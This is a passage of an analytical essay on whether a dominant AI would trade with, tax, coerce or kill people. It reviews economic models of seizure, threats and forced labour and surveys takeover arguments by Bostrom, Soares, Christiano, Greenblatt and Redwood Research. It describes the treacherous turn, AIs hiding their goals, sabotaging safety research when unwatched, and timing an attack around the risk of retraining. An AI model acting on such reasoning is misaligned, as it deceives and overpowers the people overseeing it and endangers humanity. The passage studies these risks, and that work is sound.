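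Thompson allows that the AI might encourage production by limiting its own power. It could fix its tax rates in advance, cap its total share or promise a fair hearing before taking anything. If people believed these promises, they might produce enough extra zinc to make up for what the AI had given up.

People would be better off under such a ruler than under one that looted them, but they still could not refuse to pay, and the tax that suits the AI might leave them very little. Thompson treats humanity as a single producer, so his result does not show that any particular person would be safe. An AI that spared people only for their output would have no reason to feed those who would never produce more than they consumed, such as many people who are old or seriously ill.

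### Whether people would stay worth taxing

The threshold depends on how much the AI can get without people's willing work. If machines raised its yearly takings after a seizure from 5 to 20, the threshold would rise from 0.74 to 0.875. If they raised them to 30, the same as the tax, the threshold would reach 1. Seizure would then be better for an AI with any discount factor below 1, because taxing would never recover the income it gave up in the first year.

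Thompson assumes that this won't happen, citing comparative advantage in a footnote. Even if the AI could make zinc more efficiently than people, it might have better uses for its processing power, such as designing tiny machines or interstellar engineering. It would then gain by leaving the zinc to people.

Salib and Goldstein develop this argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* with the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while her accountant, Betty, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but half an hour of her time is worth $500, so she hires Betty.

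An AI is more likely to run short of computer chips or energy than of time, because it can copy itself. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If chips are scarce, it should save them for finding primes and hire people to maintain its servers. People don't need advanced chips to live, so in return the AI can give them things it can easily supply, such as energy or the formula for a vaccine. This arrangement could last however intelligent the AI became, because there are infinitely many primes to find.

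The argument fails if energy is scarce. People need energy to live, and an AI that is better at every task would use less of it by maintaining the servers itself than by having people do it. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power production and let people starve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a more general objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He accepts that two countries can both gain from trade when one is better at producing everything. In his example, trade cuts the hours needed to make hot dogs and buns from 26 to 25 in the more productive country and from 50 to 45 in the other. But the calculation assumes that the workers in both countries go on existing. When cars replaced horses, people could still have found some work for a horse, but that work was not always worth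 the cost of feeding the horse.

The difficulty is that an AI may have a more profitable use for the land that feeds people. Suppose a person lives on food from one field and does work worth 10 a year to an AI, which could earn 50 a year by covering the field with solar panels. If the person will be there anyway, the AI gains by employing them. But it would gain 40 a year more by taking the field and letting them starve.

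The same can happen to someone with no land to lose. Suppose a person can turn one unit of wire into either one paperclip or two staples, while an AI can turn it into three of either. The person has a comparative advantage in staples, because they give up only half a paperclip for each staple they make, while the AI gives up a whole one. But if competition among AIs lowers the price of a staple to a third of a unit of wire, the person's two staples sell for less than the wire used to make them.

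Yudkowsky applies this to sunlight. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, which he compares to $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Someone could sell Arnault a cookie for $77 only if he wanted it that much and couldn't buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people could keep their sunlight through trade only if they used it to make something worth more to a superintelligence than anything it could make with that light itself. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

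In the discussion of *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a reader objected that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work, but not that it will pay enough to eat. The author agreed, but still expected people to do better than horses, because people differ enough from AIs to specialise and because they would own the AIs and spend the profits on things that other people make. Under a dominant AI, people would no longer have those profits to spend.

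Salib and Goldstein's argument is strongest while chips are scarce and energy is plentiful. The chip shortage might not last, since the AI would have strong reason to build more chip factories. More chips would need more electricity and more land for power plants, until the AI was short of the same things that people need to live.

### What ants could sell

Ants could do many useful jobs for people, although people do not trade with them. This comparison is a common way to dismiss the idea that a dominant AI would trade with people, and it suggests that ants have nothing people want. But ants could clean pipes, chase other insects off crops or carry glue into cracks too small for a human hand. A million ants eat roughly 2 kg of food a day, so $5 worth of sugar might be enough to hire them to clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria.

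People don't hire ants because nobody can tell an ant colony what to do or promise it sugar for doing it, and the ants might not remember the deal five minutes later. But an AI could explain to people what it wanted, and most people can keep an agreement. Even a very simple agreement could be worthwhile. For example, many householders would give ants a plate of honey to leave the kitchen if the ants could understand the offer.

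This shows that a large gap in intelligence does not by itself rule out trade. But ants can do things that people cannot yet do cheaply with machines, while an AI may one day be able to do everything at least as cheaply as people can. Being able to communicate would not help people much then. Critics also point out that people communicate with dogs to some extent but rarely bargain with them, and instead breed them to want to obey. An AI might likewise find it cheaper to change people than to pay them.

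Some of the deals would be threats, such as telling ants to leave a house or be poisoned. An AI that wanted a city's land could give the people living there the same choice.

### How long AI would need people for chips, power and repair

People currently make the chips that AI systems run on, operate the power stations and repair the data centres. While that continues, an AI that seized everything might harm itself, because the workers it had taken from might stop maintaining its hardware. Suppose that after a seizure it would lose 20 each year afterwards instead of gaining 5. With the other figures unchanged, the threshold would fall from 0.74 to 70/120, or about 0.58, so even a fairly impatient AI would prefer to tax.

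Salib and Goldstein doubt that people will keep their general advantage in physical work for very long, given the investment in autonomous cars, drones and AI systems that can handle more than text. They think some jobs could take much longer to automate, because training data may be hard to get and robots may lack the sense of touch needed for delicate work. AI systems also still fail at tasks that seem easy, which makes it difficult to predict what they will master next. Salib and Goldstein do not say when people would lose their last advantage.

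Forecasts of AI's general abilities give a rough idea of the timing. Thompson cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. He also notes that in June 2025, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in 2033, ten years earlier than forecasters had expected in 2020.

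Neither forecast is about when an AI could manage without people. That could come later, because the AI would need enough robots and factories as well as the ability to run them. It could also come sooner, because an AI that can make chips, generate power and carry out repairs well enough to keep itself running does not have to outperform people at every task.

An AI that expected to need people for only ten more years might still do better to tax them for a year and then decide again than to seize everything now. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the original figures, seizing everything immediately is worth 145, while taxing for a year and then seizing is worth 30 + 0.9 × 145, or 160.5. Waiting another year is better than seizing now under the same condition that makes taxing for ever better, except that *s* now stands for what the AI could get in the following year if it had already seized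 everything.

An AI with this discount factor would therefore keep taxing until it could get about 22 a year from machines without people's cooperation. It would then seize everything, even though the tax still brought in 30. People might see this coming and stop investing in things they expected to lose. The tax would then bring in less, and the seizure would come sooner.

### Payment in advance

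Thompson's bleakest case is an overwhelmingly strong AI that gets only one chance to take people's zinc. This could happen if there were many such AIs and none had a secure claim to what people owned. An AI that might not be there to collect future taxes would have no reason to limit itself to a tax that preserved future production.

Thompson argues that people could still protect themselves by producing very little, since the AI cannot steal zinc that does not exist yet. The AI would take a large surplus, but it would gain little by stealing from people who produce only what they need. It could then either ignore them and get its resources elsewhere, or pay them in advance to produce more. This is the only one of his cases in which an AI that people cannot punish pays for what it gets.

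Let *E* be the value of the deal to the AI after paying, *I* what it gets by ignoring people, and β the factor by which it discounts the wait for delivery. It pays in advance if β*E* is at least *I*, or

$$\beta \ge \frac{I}{E}.$$

If the zinc is worth 50 to the AI after payment and its next-best option is worth 40, the AI pays as long as β is at least 0.8. With a next-best option worth 49, β has to be at least 0.98. If machines could produce zinc as cheaply as people do, the AI would have no reason to pay, just as a ruler would have no reason to tax.

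People keep their side of the bargain because the AI would otherwise take whatever they had. Thompson based this case on the economist Peter Leeson's study of bandits in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule, in which the threat of robbery also shaped trade on credit. Thompson says people are worse off under this arrangement than under a ruler that taxes them. But in his own ranking of outcomes, people who receive payment get their best possible result, while people who pay the tax lose.

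People have this bargaining power only if they can refuse to work, and Thompson assumes the AI cannot force them. An AI strong enough to take all their zinc might also control their food, and could feed only those who produced a surplus. Suppose it would gain *F* from forced work after paying for guards. If the zinc arrived at the same time either way, the AI would force people to work whenever *F* was greater than *E*. Patience would not help them, because it affects both options equally.

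Thompson discusses slavery only in his conclusion, as another case of a ruler with a lasting stake. A patient AI that owned people would give them food, healthcare and education if these raised their output, and would avoid torture that reduced it. He thinks this would protect people from gratuitous cruelty. The AI would still have reason to be cruel when cruelty got more work out of them. Slave owners in the American South had a lasting stake in people they had paid a great deal for, yet former slaves' accounts of whipping and other brutality are very common.

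### When threats get work done

The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, explained the different uses of forced labour by distinguishing effort from care. Carrying ore takes mainly effort, which an overseer can see and increase with threats. Skilled work takes more care, and fear and anger tend to make people worse at tasks that require thought. A resentful worker can also do a lot of damage unnoticed, so rewards usually work better than threats for skilled work.

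Fenoaltea found this pattern in mining. In the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the rock were free. Slaves who mined in the Chocó region of Colombia separated precious metal from loose deposits, which took more care than strength, and they won their freedom unusually often.

The value of the property workers could damage also mattered. Fenoaltea estimated that each slave in the American South worked with about $200 of easily damaged property, roughly a quarter of the average slave's price. In Roman Italy, one slave could look after vines that cost about five times the slave's price to plant. Fenoaltea thought the greater care that ancient crops needed helped explain why slave gangs on Roman estates were less efficient than those in the Americas.

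*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models how much force an employer would choose to use. The employer spends money on "guns", meaning anything that makes refusing the job worse for the worker, such as armed guards or confiscated identity papers. The employer then offers a wage for success and perhaps a punishment for failure. A worker who could otherwise expect *u* elsewhere can expect only *u* − *g* after refusing, where *g* is the amount of coercion, and so will accept a worse offer.

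Each unit of coercion lets the employer cut the wage for success by one unit. If the worker succeeds with probability *a*, the employer saves *a* on average. Coercion therefore saves more when workers try harder, because they succeed more often and the employer would otherwise have to pay them more often. The employer adds coercion until the next unit costs as much as it saves. If the cost of coercion is *ηg*²/2, for example, the next unit costs *ηg*, so the employer chooses

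$$g = \frac{a}{\eta}.$$

If *η* is 1, the employer chooses 0.5 units of coercion when the worker succeeds half the time and 0.8 units when the worker succeeds 80% of the time. Halving *η* makes coercion cheaper and doubles the amount the employer chooses, even if the worker tries no harder.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that coercion makes people work harder but reduces total welfare. If effort stays the same, total welfare falls because each unit of coercion takes one unit of welfare from the worker and saves the employer only *a*, which is less than one, and the employer also has to pay for the guns. An AI that gave no weight to the worker's welfare would count only its own savings and costs.

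Other results in the paper are discouraging for people who work for a dominant AI. Employers use more coercion when workers have worse alternatives, and people would have few alternatives if one AI controlled most land and industry. More productive employers also use more coercion, because each success is worth more to them. Salib and Goldstein hope that an AI with extremely valuable chips would pay people well to look after the chips. But if the AI could easily use force, the chips' value would give it more reason to threaten those workers.

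High wages would not prove that people were working freely. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that coerced workers have often earned almost as much as comparable free workers, since an employer can use threats to make people take a job and still pay them for doing it well.

Skills that workers could use elsewhere give them some protection. In the model, workers who become more productive in their current job face more coercion, so they would rather learn skills that would help them elsewhere than skills that are useful only there. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think this may help explain why employers have used forced labour mainly for low-skilled work that takes a lot of effort.

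Much of the work an AI would need from people takes skill and care. Technicians in a chip factory or data centre handle equipment worth far more than Roman vines, and a small, deliberate mistake could be hard to trace. An AI that depended on them would have good reason to reward them instead of relying on threats. It might have less reason if it could watch every worker all the time and recognise careless work at once. But an AI that could judge every movement of a technician's hands might also be close to controlling a robot that could do the job.

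## The case that a decisive advantage makes coercion cheap

An AI that controlled such robots would no longer need people's labour. If it could also defeat any resistance, people would have very little left to bargain with. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called a lead of this size a decisive strategic advantage. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have long argued that a superintelligence with such a lead would be deadly, including in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

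The case combines four claims. An AI could become almost certain to win a conflict with people. It would then gain more by taking everything than by accepting any division. People would remain a danger to it, because they could build a rival AI. And it would lose little by fighting, because of its speed and its ability to copy itself. These claims rest on different assumptions, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

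### Almost certain success

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". An AI with such an advantage could overpower all opposition with little risk of failure. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition, since a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

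Historical examples are hard to find. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject led by Katja Grace (2014), one participant suggested the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men twice defeated empires of millions. Others objected that the Spanish had help from the diseases they brought and from large numbers of local rebels. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that an AI could find allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, in which the AI advised one side and somehow ended up in charge. But an AI that won this way would depend on people until quite late and would have to keep its allies willing or deceived.

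Another suggested example was the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. A sceptic answered that the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing, so losing a few cities would hardly have crippled it. A third participant recalled Bostrom's point about risk aversion. A government with an equal chance of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably not attack, but an AI that didn't mind the risk might. Such an AI could start a war without a decisive advantage.

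The discussion also covered how one AI project could get so far ahead. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano noted that even a 10,000-fold increase would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Someone else replied that the project would not need to outproduce everyone if it could defeat their armies or steal wealth faster than the economy grew.

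Christiano doubted that theft would be an AI's strength, because war takes large investments in personnel and equipment and AI seemed better suited to production. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant company's assets than the company was to get away with robbing the world. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised people. For example, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself with 90% if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else. If progress was slower, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

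So the claim that success would be almost certain mostly depends on a sudden jump. Assadi thinks a software intelligence explosion is unlikely, while Yudkowsky takes such jumps much more seriously. They could agree about what an AI with a decisive advantage would do and still disagree about whether any AI will have one.

### Why take everything

In the bargaining model, people can hope to keep something unless the AIs are certain to win and the war would destroy nothing.

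*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent close to that limit. Its universe consists of separate regions, and people could live in one of them. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and the resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there. Its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and picks the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally.

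Their main result is about a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in a region that may use resources at first but eventually replaces them and yields something new. Solar panels are an example, because they take energy to make but later generate more than that. Suppose an agent is indifferent to the region where people live and has a cheap lunch available there. If the resources gained would let it do better in other regions than it could without them, every optimal plan takes some resources from people's region. The same is true of an agent that cares a little about the region, as long as its gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose from any change to the region.

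They illustrate this with a universe made of bits, each a 0 or a 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose people's region has four bits and the agent's own region has four 0s. If the agent leaves people alone, it has to burn two of its own bits to change the other two, and ends up with two 1s. If it burns all four of people's bits, it ends up with four. So an agent that placed some value on leaving people's region untouched would do so only if it valued that at least as much as two 1s.

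Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote partly in answer to people who expected advanced AI to behave well, such as Mark Waser, who had argued that cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal. They replied that an agent will trade only while it gains more from trade than from taking the same resources by force or other means. They thought trade might well be the easiest way to get resources from people, but only if the machine was not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. An agent with a decisive strategic advantage would rearrange the places where people live if it gained far more by doing so, even if people could not survive there afterwards.

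Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave people alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answered that such an agent could take Earth's resources as well as those in the rest of space, and would leave Earth alone only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. They estimated that the living things on an average square metre of land hold about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy, and that the same area receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, so burning the living things would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight.

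The theorem proves less than these replies suggest. It shows that an indifferent agent will do something in people's region that brings in new resources, and buying resources would count. This rules out an agent that ignores people, but whether the agent trades or steals depends on which brings in more, which the theorem doesn't determine. The theorem also applies only if the agent can take resources without a lasting loss, so it would not cover a seizure if people would respond by destroying the agent's data centres.

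The model also assumes an agent that always finds the best plan, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge no real system can do. It includes other agents only as part of what the agent can predict. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, groups their paper with other attempts to show formally that AI is likely to seek power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals but thinks it may not predict much, because one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give. For example, an AI might have to choose between an alliance with a government and control of a power grid, each of which would let it do things that the other would not.

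### The danger of a rival AI

An AI might have reason to act against people even if they owned nothing it wanted. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another. They might have no chance against the first by themselves, but the second could be a serious opponent. He thinks killing people would be easier for the AI than watching them closely enough to stop every attempt to build a rival, especially if they were trying to evade it.

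People could build a rival AI only if they could still get the chips, electricity and expertise. An AI strong enough to kill everyone could presumably seize the chip factories and data centres instead of killing people. One person who replied to Soares thought that even running several superintelligent AI police officers per person would take little energy compared with what people need to stay alive. Christiano, in the same discussion, guessed that a moderately advanced civilisation could use far less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from people to well below one in a billion.

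Both replies are about an AI that has already won and has plenty of resources. During or soon after a takeover, an AI might have no police to spare and might not know where all the chips were. Christiano accepted that killing most people could be the easiest way for a weak AI to win. So fear of a rival gives an AI a strong reason to take control of computing, and a reason to kill people mainly while its control is incomplete.

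### Speed and copies

Bostrom thought digital minds would eventually have enormous advantages over biological ones, partly because they are easy to copy and edit. These advantages weaken one of Barnett's arguments for lawful work, that every ally an AI recruits could expose its plan. If each of 100 human accomplices has a 1% chance of giving the plan away, the chance that nobody does is about 37%. An AI could use copies of itself instead, and copies with the same goals would have no reason to betray it or ask for a share of the gains.

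Copies also make losses easier to replace. A government that loses soldiers has to train new ones, while an AI with secure backups would lose only the machines. An AI that thought a hundred times as fast as a person would have more than three months of thinking time each day, so it could plan a response to people's next move before they had agreed on that move. A participant in Grace's discussion pointed out that when someone develops a new kind of AI, the world may already have many times the hardware it needs. The new AI could then copy itself quickly without waiting for more chips.

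But copies need electricity and cooling, and fast thinking does not speed up physical processes such as concrete setting. An AI that had escaped onto thousands of machines might still have no way to repair them. It might also face other AIs that were just as fast and worked for the people it was attacking. Copies could turn against each other if their goals changed as they learned.

Speed and copying would also help an honest AI, which could take a million jobs at once and work through the night. These abilities would favour force only if they reduced the losses from fighting by more than they increased the gains from work.

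### Why a threat can cost less than an offer

An AI with a large advantage could often get what it wanted without fighting. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) pointed out that promises use up resources when they work, while threats use them up when they fail. Someone who accepts an offer has to be paid, but a threat doesn't have to be carried out if the other side obeys.

Suppose an AI wants computing capacity. It can give up 10 units of resources in an offer that the owner is sure to accept, or it can make a threat that the owner will obey 90% of the time. If the AI loses 40 units by punishing a refusal, the threat loses it an average of only 0.1 × 40, or 4 units. Adding a 20% risk of retaliation that would make the AI lose 50 units raises the average loss from 4 to 14, so the offer becomes the better choice. The average losses are equal when the risk of retaliation is 12%.

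This leaves out what the AI loses by going without the capacity when the owner refuses. Let *V* be the value of the capacity to the AI, *w* the price of the offer, *q* the chance that the owner obeys the threat, *c* the cost of punishment, *r* the risk of retaliation and *L* the damage it would do. The offer leaves the AI with *V* − *w*, and the threat leaves it with *qV* − (1 − *q*)*c* − *rL* on average. The threat is better if

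$$(1-q)(V+c) + rL < w.$$

With the figures above and no retaliation, this is true only if the capacity is worth less than 60. Above that, a 10% chance of getting nothing outweighs the 6 that the threat saves. If the owner obeyed 99% of the time, the threat would be better for any capacity worth less than 960. A decisive strategic advantage would bring *q* close to 1 and *r* close to 0, so even a small payment would cost more than a threat.

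In *The Power of Positive Sanctions* (1971), the political scientist David Baldwin argued that making a threat or a promise bigger makes it more likely to work. Whoever makes a bigger threat is therefore less likely to have to carry it out, while whoever makes a bigger promise owes a larger reward if it works. As a result, people who are unsure what will be enough tend to make their threats too big and their promises too small. Baldwin also inferred that promises are most attractive when success is unlikely. Governments can enforce the law with threats because most people would obey anyway, and punishing the few who don't costs much less than rewarding everyone who does.

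Bigger threats are not always better, because a threat may fail and have to be carried out. Schelling considered a threat that might fail for reasons unrelated to its size, such as the message never arriving. Suppose the AI gains 1 if it is obeyed and loses 12 if it carries out the threat, and the threat has a 10% chance of failing this way. If the AI commits itself to punishing any refusal, its expected gain is 0.9 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.3, so it would do better to make no threat.

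Now suppose the AI commits to only a one-in-four chance of punishing a refusal. The owner gets 0 by obeying, 1 by refusing and going unpunished, and −4 by refusing and being punished. Refusing is now worth 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 4, or −0.25, so the owner is still better off obeying. The AI can expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.25 × 12, or 0.6. An AI without a decisive advantage could use limited threats like this when it could not bear the losses from carrying out a larger one every time.

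Baldwin hypothesized that threats have other drawbacks. They provoke resistance to the threat itself, on top of any objection to the demand, and make people less willing to cooperate on other matters and in later years. They also require more surveillance, because someone who obeys only from fear has no reason to obey when nobody can check. On the other hand, a reputation for paying people off encourages others to cause trouble so that they will be paid too. An AI that expected to need people's help for decades would have to take all of this into account, but one with a decisive advantage could probably ignore people's resentment and might be able to watch them with little effort.

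A threat may be hard to tell from an offer. Baldwin classified them by what the recipient expected beforehand, and discussed Schelling's example of someone who rocks a boat until the other passenger agrees to row. Once the boat is rocking, a promise to stop looks like a reward. Similarly, an AI could cut off a city's electricity and then offer to sell it back. The residents might be glad to accept, but the deal would still be coercive because they would be paying to end a harm the AI had caused.

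### Would a dominant AI spare people?

There are three separate questions: whether an AI would take control by force, whether it would kill people, and whether it would leave them anything. An AI could seize the world's armies and power stations while most people survived. It could acquire its factories lawfully and then make the planet uninhabitable by running them. It could also keep everyone alive but take everything they owned.

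In his post about AI killing people, Soares argues that an AI wholly indifferent to them would have no reason to give up anything to keep them alive. It could use the energy in living things to work a little faster, and if it enclosed the Sun to collect its light, Earth would freeze. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, Bostrom similarly imagined an AI covering the Earth's surface with solar panels, reactors and computing centres, perhaps within weeks, and people dying because their habitat is gone.

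Soares answers the objection that people have not killed all the cows by saying that people don't yet know how to turn a cow's matter into something more useful to them. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, there may be far fewer cows. Likewise, he thinks a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. This argument goes further than the one about comparative advantage because it concerns the matter in people's bodies as well as the land that feeds them.

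Christiano replied that Soares should quantify what an AI would lose by sparing people. He guessed that killing them would increase its resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Most of the loss from sparing them would come from delay, because the AI would have to build slowly enough not to wreck the climate. He thought this would slow it down by about a month, which is very little compared with how long it could use the resources of space.

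If sparing people took only a trillionth of an AI's resources, even a slight concern for them could be enough to save them. Christiano put a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year, and noted that people would spend much more than that on protecting the environment, or even on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He thought an AI's preferences would probably be messy too, so nobody could be confident that it would have no concern for people.

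Christiano still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50%. He thought the most likely cause of human extinction was a conflict between powerful AIs. An AI at war might not accept a month's delay to keep people alive, because developing even a few days faster could win the war, though it would hardly matter to a civilisation as a whole. Competition between AIs could endanger people if it became a war, whereas Barnett and Assadi hoped it would protect them because AIs that feared each other would uphold the law. Christiano also thought a weak AI might kill many people during a takeover, for example by carrying out threats, and that some AIs might dislike people or want to turn the whole Earth into a data centre.

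Soares agreed that he had not thought much about these possibilities. He did not expect long wars over resources, because he thought a single AI could gain a decisive advantage more easily than Christiano believed. He considered it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling people, but expected it to replace them with a version that suited it better. He also insisted that his post was only about an AI that did not care at all. The two therefore disagreed more about how likely an AI is to be completely indifferent than about what an indifferent AI would do.

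Both sides' arguments about how much an AI would lose by sparing people give it little reason to trade with them. If keeping people alive reduces the value of control by a billionth, an AI can take control by force and still let them live.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In a later analysis, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. His definition of a takeover leaves out cases in which AIs gain power by paying people and mostly keep their side of the deal, so the estimates do not show how likely AIs are to choose force. He called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

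He separated three causes of death:

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth after the takeover | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die | 15% |
| A wish to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to death | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth does not cause extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

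Together these give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases he expected about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people killed is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

Greenblatt agrees with Soares that industrial growth would kill everyone if AIs had complete power and no reason to keep people alive. But he thinks sparing people would probably delay the AIs by less than a month and use well under a billionth of their eventual resources. He gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a small motive to spare people, which might be their own concern for people or compensation from someone else who cared, such as aliens they met later. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, which leaves around a 70% chance that the AIs would have such a motive and that it would be enough. His final estimate is somewhat more hopeful,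 partly because some AIs might care much more about people.

A small motive might fail because the AIs were racing each other, never got around to such a minor task, or were too impatient to accept a month's delay. Greenblatt points out that impatient AIs would be less interested in a slow takeover and more willing to make deals with people.

Small motives to spare people would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover, when killing people might decide whether the AIs win. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AIs are weaker, because they would be less sure of winning without killing people. A decisive advantage therefore makes force more attractive to an AI but reduces its need to kill. It might also spare people to keep human allies during the transition.

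One reader objected that a billionth of everything an AI could reach might still be a whole galaxy. He argued that an AI that valued people's survival slightly, but valued another galaxy more, would take the galaxy, just as someone who likes peaches far more than apples spends the whole budget on peaches. Greenblatt answered that by a small motive he meant being willing to give up about a billionth of one's resources, however large that amount was. He thought this was fairly natural, since even quite utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Another reader thought such concern was a human habit that a superintelligence was unlikely to share. If the critics are right, Christiano's tiny fractions offer much less protection, because the AI would compare people's lives with everything it could do with a galaxy.

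People who survived might not keep much. Greenblatt thinks an AI with only a slight concern for them might boil the oceans and house them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He estimates that the software option would take perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources, and he counts it as death for anyone who would not have agreed to it. Soares did not rule out people getting a small future on an asteroid or in an alien zoo, but he thought this mattered little compared with losing the rest of the universe. One of his critics replied that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed.

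## The view that cooperation would come first and coercion later

On this third view, an AI whose goals never changed would cooperate while it was weak and use force once it was strong. It could at first behave like Barnett's AI, which obeys the law because people can still punish it, and a few years later like Soares's, which takes everything because nobody can stop it.

In Carlsmith's framework, an AI could switch from cooperation to coercion because its chance of success rose, even if its goals stayed the same. The AI in the earlier example had no inhibitions and valued success at 100, failure at 0 and its benign alternative at 60, so it would attack only if its chance of success were above 60%. It would trade at 30% and attack if its chance later rose to 95%.

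### The treacherous turn

Bostrom called this pattern the treacherous turn in *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines a period in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians, but smarter systems make fewer of these mistakes, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a closed environment, where it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. They release it, and once it is strong enough, it attacks without warning or provocation. The safety record was accurate, but all of it came from AIs that were too weak to gain by attacking.

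An Alignment Forum entry, *Treacherous Turn*, describes two thresholds, one above which an AI can take what it wants by force and another above which it can resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals. An AI might pass them at different times. For example, an AI that had copied itself to computers in many countries might be hard to shut down long before it could defeat an army. In the meantime, it would have less need to seem friendly but might still gain more from trade than from war.

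The early phase may involve a lot of deception. The AI does useful work, and people could refuse to employ it, but it may gain more power by making them falsely believe that it shares their goals. An AI that sold its work without misleading anyone about its aims would be cooperating, even if it attacked years later.

Bostrom also describes a treacherous turn in which the AI does not plan to betray anyone at first. An AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy might start by giving helpful answers and earning the sponsor money. Later it might work out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. If it is still too weak to overcome resistance, it may hide the idea until it is stronger.

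### When an AI would rather bargain

Omohundro's argument about AI drives is most worrying for an AI that would almost certainly defeat humanity. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), Carl Shulman, who studies risks from advanced AI, considered AIs that might plausibly defeat humanity but could not count on it. Such an AI is less likely to succeed and therefore less motivated to try. Shulman argued that whether it cooperates or attacks depends on how it values cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression.

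Shulman suggested that if developers could not make AIs reliably safe, they might still reduce the risk by building AIs whose demands take few resources to satisfy. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would value an offer of 1% of all resources at only 1 out of a possible 100, so it should attack if its chance of success is above 1%. An AI that mainly wants to keep a few servers running might value the same offer at 95, so it should attack only if its chance of success is above 95%. He also suggested that people make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by winning.

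*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies similar reasoning to AIs that hide their goals and act strategically, but have less than a 1% chance of ending up with significant control. Redwood imagines a model called CoCo-Q. In March 2028, it mostly does its work because it has no good opportunity to seize power, but it sometimes sabotages safety research when it thinks nobody will notice. Its more capable successor, released that December, eventually takes over. Redwood thinks people might have prevented the takeover by paying CoCo-Q to reveal its misalignment, report security flaws and stop the sabotage.

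Even an AI that always wants more resources might accept a deal to help people. Suppose people have a 50% chance of controlling the future, a later AI has 49% and the early AI has 1%. If the early AI's help would raise people's chance to 70%, they could promise it 5% of whatever they ended up controlling. The AI could then expect 3.5% instead of 1%, and people 66.5% instead of 50%. A stronger AI with a 60% chance of taking everything would have no reason to accept 5% and would want much more.

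Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the argument that an AI strong enough to attempt a takeover, but unsure of success, might cooperate if offered a deal. Without such an offer, the AI may have little to lose by attacking.

### Whether to wait

An AI that expects to grow stronger has reason to wait, as long as it expects to be around with the same goals. Suppose its chance of success is *p*₁ now and will be *p*₂ next year. In the meantime there is a chance *h* that developers will retrain or replace it, an outcome it values at 0, the same as a failed takeover. Attacking now is worth *p*₁*W*, while waiting to attack is worth (1 − *h*)*p*₂*W*. Attacking now is therefore better if

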